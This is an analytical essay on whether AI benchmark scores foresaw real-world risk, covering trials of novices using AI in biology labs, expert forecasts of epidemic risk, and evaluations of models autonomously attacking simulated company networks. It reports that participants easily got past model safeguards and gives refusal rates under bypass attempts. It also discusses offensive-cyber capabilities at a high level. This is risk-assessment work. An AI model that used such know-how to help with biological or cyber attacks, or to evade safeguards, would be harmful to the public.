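Before anyone knew how well models would do, specialists had estimated how a high score would change the risk of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

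Most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio compared o3 with five teams of virologists and found that it already matched the best one.

The early pass doesn't show that the risk had risen fivefold. People who expect AI to fail a test for years will take a pass as a sign of great ability. When a model passes five years early, AI may have advanced faster than they thought, or the test may have been easier than they thought. If the test was easier, they no longer have the same reason to raise their risk estimate to 1.5%.

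Another of the experts' answers suggests that they read too much into the test. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, slightly lower than their median for a high test score. A high score is only indirect evidence of that ability, so we would expect it to raise the estimate by less. The two medians are imprecise, but the experts seem to have found a high score at least as alarming as the ability itself.

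In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey by the institute, which questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists months after o3 had matched the top team. The respondents' median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The comparison is loose because these were different people, but it also shows no sign of a fivefold increase.

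### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run from June to August 2025 by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) were a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set a goal for each task and supplied the equipment, but gave no instructions on how to reach the goal.

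The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 could use only the internet. All participants took a four-hour course in using AI before they were assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

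| Task | Succeeded without AI | Succeeded with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people without AI and four with it completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

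Among all participants, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant on any single task. It came closest to significance for growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the others succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference. That comparison is less reliable than the one between the full groups because people knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep attending.

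Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helped at all was 86%.

They also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. A statistical model that allowed for this put the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

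The same few people tended to succeed at everything. Five people in the group without AI and four in the group with it finished the core tasks. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, the rates in the table would imply about one finisher without AI and one or two with it. Part of the reason is that participants could only try to produce the virus after they had succeeded at growing cells. But differences between people probably matter too. If so, the average effect on 77 novices is a poor guide to how much AI helps the most capable of them, who are also the most likely to succeed at something dangerous.

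### How much a null result from this trial tells us

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were so low that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges. The researchers later calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant result if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

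The trial would miss significance about 95% of the time if AI had no effect, 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and 27% of the time if it tripled them. Compared with no effect, the likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.67 for a doubling (0.64/0.95) and 0.28 for a tripling (0.27/0.95). Someone who thought a doubling and no effect equally likely before the trial should still give the doubling a 40% chance after a non-significant result. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22%. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a large effect than non-significance alone, since the AI group did slightly worse.

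### What the forecasters got wrong

Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the share of each group that would finish the core tasks. The last column of the table shows the median forecast for the group with AI divided by the median for the group without it.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
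| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The trial clearly contradicts the forecast that 27% of the AI group would finish, but not the forecast that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, which is inside the confidence interval. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the furthest off, yet their medians imply almost the same benefit from AI as Hong and colleagues' combined estimate of 1.3 for the core tasks. Part of the forecasters' error was therefore misjudging how hard the work is for novices, with or without AI.

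Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and a small change was reasonable after such an imprecise result. The forecasters also said that they would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double their estimate, since an attacker also needs materials, time and a motive.

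Specialists now expected 7% of an AI group to finish if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They had previously underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated how much AI would help novices. Their new forecast of slow improvement could be another underestimate.

### Was hands-on skill the obstacle?

A common explanation for the trial's result is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a novice still has to recognize them. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they learned more from watching someone do the work than from reading advice.

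But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. AI made no visible difference to assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is in planning.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article from SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that people use the term “tacit knowledge” for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to follow a whole procedure reliably and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and note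 that many thousands of students learn these every year.

Unlike most of those students, the trial's participants had no teachers. Their low completion rates show that eight weeks of unsupervised work was too little for nearly all of them, even with every material provided. That is consistent with the estimate of weeks to months for following a whole procedure. An attacker could take longer than eight weeks, so lack of practice may delay a determined novice more than it stops one.

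### Wrong advice from the models

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, published a reanalysis based on the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) focused on a part of the DNA task that requires no manual skill. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

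Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials, 29 could have succeeded with what they used in their last attempt. According to the notebooks, 27 of the others used a wrong combination and four used the wrong method. In the original analysis, most failures had appeared to happen at the bench, because 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them right.

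Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% for 12 out of 56. So the hands-on work was probably a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and planning a bigger one. The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, and some of those who planned badly would have failed even with a good plan.

Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often gave wrong advice about which materials to request, so the AI group asked for materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Models that beat most virologists at troubleshooting questions were unreliable at a related problem that also required only information and reasoning.

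Wrong advice better explains why AI failed to help with the DNA task than why the task was hard, since only 18% of people without AI succeeded. It could account for the whole result only if good advice would have raised the AI group's success rate well above 18%.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. By a rough calculation, these improvements could have doubled the share of people who completed the DNA task, from 16% to 32%. If all 60 people had planned correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed it. But only 18% of the group produced the virus. The workflow requires every core task, so no more than 18% could have finished it unless AI also became more helpful with producing the virus.

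### Could the novices have used AI better?

Experts write the test questions, and they know which details matter and use the right terms. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the AI's answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason high scores did not lead to success in the laboratory. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show a problem.

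If poor use of the models were the main obstacle, we might expect heavy users to have done better. In the cell-growing task, each step up in use went with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the trial can't show whether more use helped. People who were stuck may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The change among people with AI could reflect wrong answers, clumsy questions or both. These causes are hard to separate because a better model can give a useful answer even to a poor question.

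### Large uplift on a computer

AI helps novices much more when the whole task takes place on a screen. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models, while others could use only the internet. Ten participants with no scientific background did the written questions and alternated between the two conditions.

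On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts in the same study scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three question sets that had expert scores. Across all eight sets, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also reports a ratio of odds: non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is roughly right only when success is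 rare. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% succeeded with it, or 2.7 times as many.

Even after this correction, the uplift is far larger than in Active Site's trial, probably mainly because a novice can copy a model's written answer, but the model cannot do the laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues found signs of model-written text in the answers, and on most of the sets a model working alone beat novices using models. These experiments therefore partly measure the model's own ability to answer the questions, and novices sometimes make its answers worse.

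AI gave novices no advantage in one of the eight sets, a long virology design exercise, where they scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, so AI may usually help in large part by finding the right source. This result is weak evidence, though, because some models refused to help with the exercise and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

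According to Transformer, the institute has also found in its own studies that beginners with access to a language model can complete difficult laboratory work. This does not show that they succeeded because of AI, since more than half of the people without AI in Active Site's trial succeeded at growing cells.

### No large trial of newer models

The few other laboratory studies are small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees who had never worked in a laboratory of this kind tried a simple exercise with harmless bacteria, some using a reasoning model and some using only the internet. A pilot can show how to run such a trial, but it cannot measure a modest effect precisely.

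In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. The best laboratory evidence is therefore about models from mid-2025. Newer models have been found to give better advice, but no published study has measured how much better novices do with them.

The delay was mainly due to the difficulty of finding people who could run the trial, rather than to money. A team of four worked on it for over a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was under way. METR, one of whose researchers helped to lead the trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. METR proposes running such trials about every six months, to check whether people still correctly interpret the results of the quick tests that companies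 use for each release.

Trials with experts would be even harder to run, because skilled teams are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score original research. But these trials may matter more, since people who already know laboratory work can spot a model's mistakes and would not be held back, as the novices were, by needing months of practice.

### Why companies added safeguards without proof

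Anthropic and OpenAI made their decisions before these results existed. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse and theft, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models crossed its threshold for biological weapons. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model crossed the threshold. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials contributed to the decision, because novices with AI did notably better at planning how to acquire such weapons. Trials of this kind had involved only about eight to ten people.

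OpenAI then released ChatGPT agent in July, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Neither company could still cite low scores as evidence that its models knew too little to be dangerous, so both had to choose a precaution without knowing whether the models could help novices in the laboratory.

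Waiting for better evidence would have taken a long time. Active Site published its results nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4, and METR points out that safeguards probably take months to build. A company that starts only when a trial finds a serious danger will have no tested safeguards to deploy. Starting early also gives developers time to reduce how often the filters block legitimate scientific questions.

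The possible harm is also so large that even a small chance of it can justify expensive precautions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first study, experts estimated that the yearly risk of a large epidemic would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. They lowered their estimate to 0.4% if AI companies blocked attempts to get around their safeguards and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. For an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, that reduction of 0.85 percentage points would save an expected 850 lives a year. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that AI could help non-experts this much, the precautions would still save an expected 85 lives a year.

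That calculation overstates the benefit of the companies' safeguards, since it includes screening by DNA suppliers and assumes that attackers cannot switch to a less protected model. It also assumes that the safeguards work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used publicly available models from mid-2025, 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them, which shows that adding safeguards does not guarantee that they will prevent misuse. However, most of the participants' questions came from tests rather than weapons plans, and only 11% of the participants used Claude Opus 4, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic's new protections in particular.

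Safeguards mainly burden scientists whose legitimate questions a model refuses to answer, and the burden grows as models become more useful for research. Quick tests can no longer rule out the danger for any leading model. If companies apply safeguards whenever they cannot rule it out, they would have the same reason to apply them to every later model, whether or not it adds to the risk. To avoid this, a company would have to say in advance which trial results would lead it to relax its safeguards and which would lead it to strengthen them.

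Active Site's trial can be read as a partial check on the 2025 decisions, because Claude Opus 4 was among the models it tested, with the filters off. The results make it less likely that these models gave novices a large advantage in the laboratory. They do not show that the companies were wrong to act, since a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be smaller than it looked. The trial could also easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, and it did not test what people with more experience could do.

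The argument for waiting is weakest when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because it cannot later add safeguards to the copies that people already have. A company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial, and METR thinks a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely.

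## Did rising hacking scores signal the arrival of dangerous hacking ability?

In the biology trial, novices had to turn a model's advice into laboratory work. Hacking has no such step, because a model that can break into a test copy of a network can try the same thing on a real one. Rising scores should therefore be a better guide to danger in hacking than in biology. They did give warning, but a forecaster who extended the trends would have expected the danger at least a year too late.

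### From puzzles to whole networks

The easiest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels, from tasks for technically minded non-experts to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience. Even the hardest puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines.

Other tests use flaws in real software, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares several of them. In CyberGym, the model gets a description of each of 1,507 past flaws and has to write code that crashes the program. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and is harder because the model must get its own code to run on the target, although the usual protections are off. ExploitBench leaves those protections on and gives partial credit for each of 16 kinds of control the model gains. In all three tests, someone has already found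 the flaw, but an attacker needs one the target has not fixed.

Simulated company networks, which evaluators call cyber ranges, come closest to a whole attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from AISI, describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI later built a harder network, "Zero Energy".

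| Test | What it shares with a real attack | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Spotting and using a weakness | Long plans, defenders |
| Known flaws in real software | Real code, sometimes with its protections on | Finding the flaw, defenders |
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Many steps across several machines | Defenders, security tools, any penalty for setting off alerts |
| Zero Energy | Strong security settings and no planted way in | Staff who respond to alerts, cloud services, real users |

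Most of these omissions make the test easier than a real attack, but some make it harder. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. A test that starts every model from scratch doesn't measure this advantage.

### The trends before April 2026

In late 2023, models succeeded on fewer than 9% of UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By December 2025, AISI reported that the best models completed half of them and that one model had completed expert-level tasks for the first time. It estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling about every eight months, and gave this as an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress might have been faster. Models still had difficulty with test networks. AISI published results for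 the first three stages of a nine-stage network, and models were improving at the easiest of the three but seldom completed the other two.

In February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that leaving out any single model would have changed that figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The curve therefore did not depend on one model, but this range does not measure how far the next model might depart from the curve. The February estimate was internal, so outsiders still had only the eight-month figure.

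Outsiders did have other signs of faster progress. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think tank's analysis, describes Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as a notable jump. A study by the research firm Lyptus, which The Decoder covered in April, put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. It found that the best models could complete about half of the tasks that take experts three hours.

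### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organizations so they could use it to secure their software. On AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

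The highest rate of complete attacks rose from zero to 30% with one model, while the highest average number of steps completed rose from 16 out of 32 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview. This is the scoring effect described in the section on sudden jumps. The step count was a useful warning here, because Opus 4.6 getting halfway through the network was good reason to expect a complete attack fairly soon.

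Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but AISI noted that the model got stuck on the ordinary computing parts of that network, so the failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. A company can therefore pass a threshold without releasing a model under a new name, and test results for an early version can soon be out of date.

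Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times out of ten, so the gains were not limited to a single family of models.

The table extends the earlier trends to a 20-hour task, the estimated length of The Last Ones. The first two rows start from the 16-minute horizon at 80% success that AISI estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last row starts from Lyptus's three-hour horizon at 50% success.

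| Trend | Doublings needed | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's in November 2025 (8 months) | 6.2 from September 2025 | late 2029 |
| AISI's in February 2026 (4.7 months) | 6.2 from September 2025 | early 2028 |
| Lyptus's (5.7 months) | 2.7 from February 2026 | mid-2027 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, since Mythos Preview's six successes out of ten in May 2026 are close to a 50% success rate. That forecast would have been about a year too late. Much of the error probably comes from the difference in token budgets, which were 2 to 2.5 million tokens in the trend data and 100 million on the test networks. AISI had warned that its curve was not a prediction, and in May it added that its evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold.

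In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Was Mythos a leap or only hype?

Some security specialists thought the reaction to Mythos Preview was exaggerated. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests the value of such models may depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on people who can direct them and check their results. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a security executive at Cisco says the model scans code much faster and helps experienced staff reduce false alarms. Another person in the same article says it found more flaws than earlier models even with weaker instructions, which, if true,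 means it could help less skilled attackers as well as experts.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished two skills that the debate had often treated as one. An attacker must be able to find a weakness in a program and also to exploit it, which means turning it into a working attack.

There is strong evidence of a jump in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using the same method as for its general capabilities index. In April, Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend since early 2025 would have predicted for November, which put it about seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend.

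Sceptics had pointed out that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got similar scores on several benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, this was because some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and because many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. The difference became clear only on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of newly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organizations was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they were probably also searching much harder. If they had spent three times the 2025 baseline on the search in May, for example, they would have found only 20% more flaws per dollar.

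The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, had already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws. The curl result is weak evidence about how much better Mythos Preview is, because even a much better tool would find little if few flaws remained. Epoch AI also cites a startup, AISLE, which says small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. But recognizing a flaw that someone else has found is usually easier than finding it in a large program.

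Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main practical advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious, which could matter a great deal to a company whose staff have to check every report. Epoch AI also expected that wide access to the model would force companies to fix flaws much faster to avoid more successful attacks, so its review does not support the view that the model was only hype.

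### Zero Energy

After April, AISI needed a harder test. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike earlier networks, it had no route deliberately built in for the model to find.

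On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models took over the target part of the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

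A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs may still fail sometimes, but if its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of that result. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It also quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

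*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Unlike most organizations' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services or real users.

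AISI also misconfigured the network, which let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The published success rates are therefore for an easier attack than AISI had planned, and the rate for the planned attack could be lower. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same shortcut, the mistake cannot explain why that model always failed and the newer models always succeeded.

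AISI thinks that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### What a forecaster could have known

The table lists what was public at each point and what it suggested about an unaided attack on a well-secured network.

| Date | New public evidence | What a forecaster could reasonably conclude |
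|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Half of apprentice-level puzzles solved, little success on test networks | Likely some day, but years away on the trend |
| April and May 2026 | First complete attacks on weakly defended networks | Weak networks already at risk, strong ones uncertain |
| June 2026 | Exploitation seven months ahead of trend | Dates based on the old trend probably too late |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra | Possible already, but the evidence was mixed |
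| December 2026 | Zero Energy solved in every completed run | Achieved, though without defenders |

In June, another test showed that whole attacks were quickly becoming feasible. On CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end tasks from the security company Irregular, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in about 17% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29% and the newly released Mythos 5 in 37%. Some earlier leading models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, had scored zero. Forecasters can learn much more from a test that models pass some of the time than from one they always pass or always fail.

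The September evidence was harder to interpret. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in a suite built on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's experts had seen Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and only 39% when OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark from recent flaws (noze's *GPT-6 Astra*). A forecaster who relied on Irregular's results for the hardest targets would have expected Zero Energy to last for some time, and would have been more surprised in December than one who gave more weight to the rise from 34 to 86.

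Success rates on Zero Energy could not have given any warning. If AISI had built it in 2023 and tested every leading model on it, all of them up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have scored zero. Even a model with a 5% chance of success per run would fail 12 runs in a row more than half the time. Counting the stages each model completed, as AISI did for The Last Ones, might have shown that GPT-5.6 Sol was getting closer.

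### Why OpenAI rated the models "Critical"

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in hacking. In September it rated Astra Critical and reported attacks on browsers and operating systems. Those attacks are mainly evidence that Astra meets the first of the two definitions of Critical, which concerns unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

Zero Energy is relevant to the second definition, in which a model carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI gave the models an objective and no other guidance. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier networks. AISI says the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

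That reading seems fair, because the definition calls for a hardened target and Zero Energy had strong protections, even though nobody was watching it. One could argue that a target without a security team does not count as hardened, or that the setup mistake made this one easier to break into than it looked. But OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra before AISI published these results, so the rating does not depend on them, and two different kinds of evidence now support the same conclusion.

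The rating also describes what the models can do without safeguards, while ordinary users get the models with safeguards. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker who stole the model or found a reliable way past the safeguards would have something closer to what AISI tested.

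### What real attacks add

Test networks can't show how often AI gets past people who are watching for intruders, or how many attackers use it. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted growing evidence of AI in real attacks, including by groups linked to governments. But a wave of attacks did not immediately follow Mythos Preview. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers fixed flaws at record rates over the summer, with no comparable rise in attacks by late September.

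The same article reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. These incidents show that models can get into live systems as well as simulated ones. But in most cases they used basic methods, so the incidents provide little evidence about how models would do against well-defended targets.

In early November the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers often combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models, which anyone can download (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’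 in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

The increase therefore seems to have come from abilities well below OpenAI's Critical level. In late 2025, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap also held for hacking, open models would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and December 2026, around when the attacks increased. This could be a coincidence, since attackers do not need a model that good to exploit old weaknesses. Either way, for poorly protected organizations, success on The Last Ones was probably a more relevant warning than success on Zero Energy.

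Real attacks would be much stronger evidence about the Critical threshold if investigators found AI working without human direction, using previously unknown flaws, or getting past an active security team. The NCSC's November account describes none of these, but the attacks the NCSC saw were noisy and easy to detect, and its records could be missing quieter ones. The absence of such attacks also doesn't show that the best models are harmless. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview and OpenAI put safeguards on Astra, so we would expect few such attacks even if both models were capable of them.

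Without waiting for such attacks, the NCSC told all organizations after the Zero Energy results that progress in AI had changed the risks they face (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

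## Which other forecasts built on score trends failed, and why?

AI developed hacking ability earlier than the trend implied, while high biology scores led forecasters to expect too much of novices using AI. Forecasts in other fields have also been wrong in both directions. Most forecasters underestimated how fast test scores would rise, but people who used high scores to predict how much AI would help in practice have sometimes overestimated it.

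### Scores that rose faster than forecast

In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks for June of each of the next four years.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
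| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (with images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best model had scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest opened. The forecasters did not expect a score above 50% until 2025, but a model achieved one in 2022.

The contest paid only about $20 per question on average, and its website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from a group with a strong record, and that group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

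Some forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that his predictions and those of the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were close for both MATH, which reached 69.6%, and MMLU. He had listed ways researchers could raise each score and estimated the gain from each method. Most of the improvements he listed for MATH happened, although he forgot that newer models would also train on more data.

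Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again much too low. The central forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the methods of two existing models would give 74.2%. Two good forecasts are limited evidence that his approach is reliable, but it can reveal improvements that past scores don't show.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, pandemics and other threats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they gave to the AI results that later occurred.

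| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
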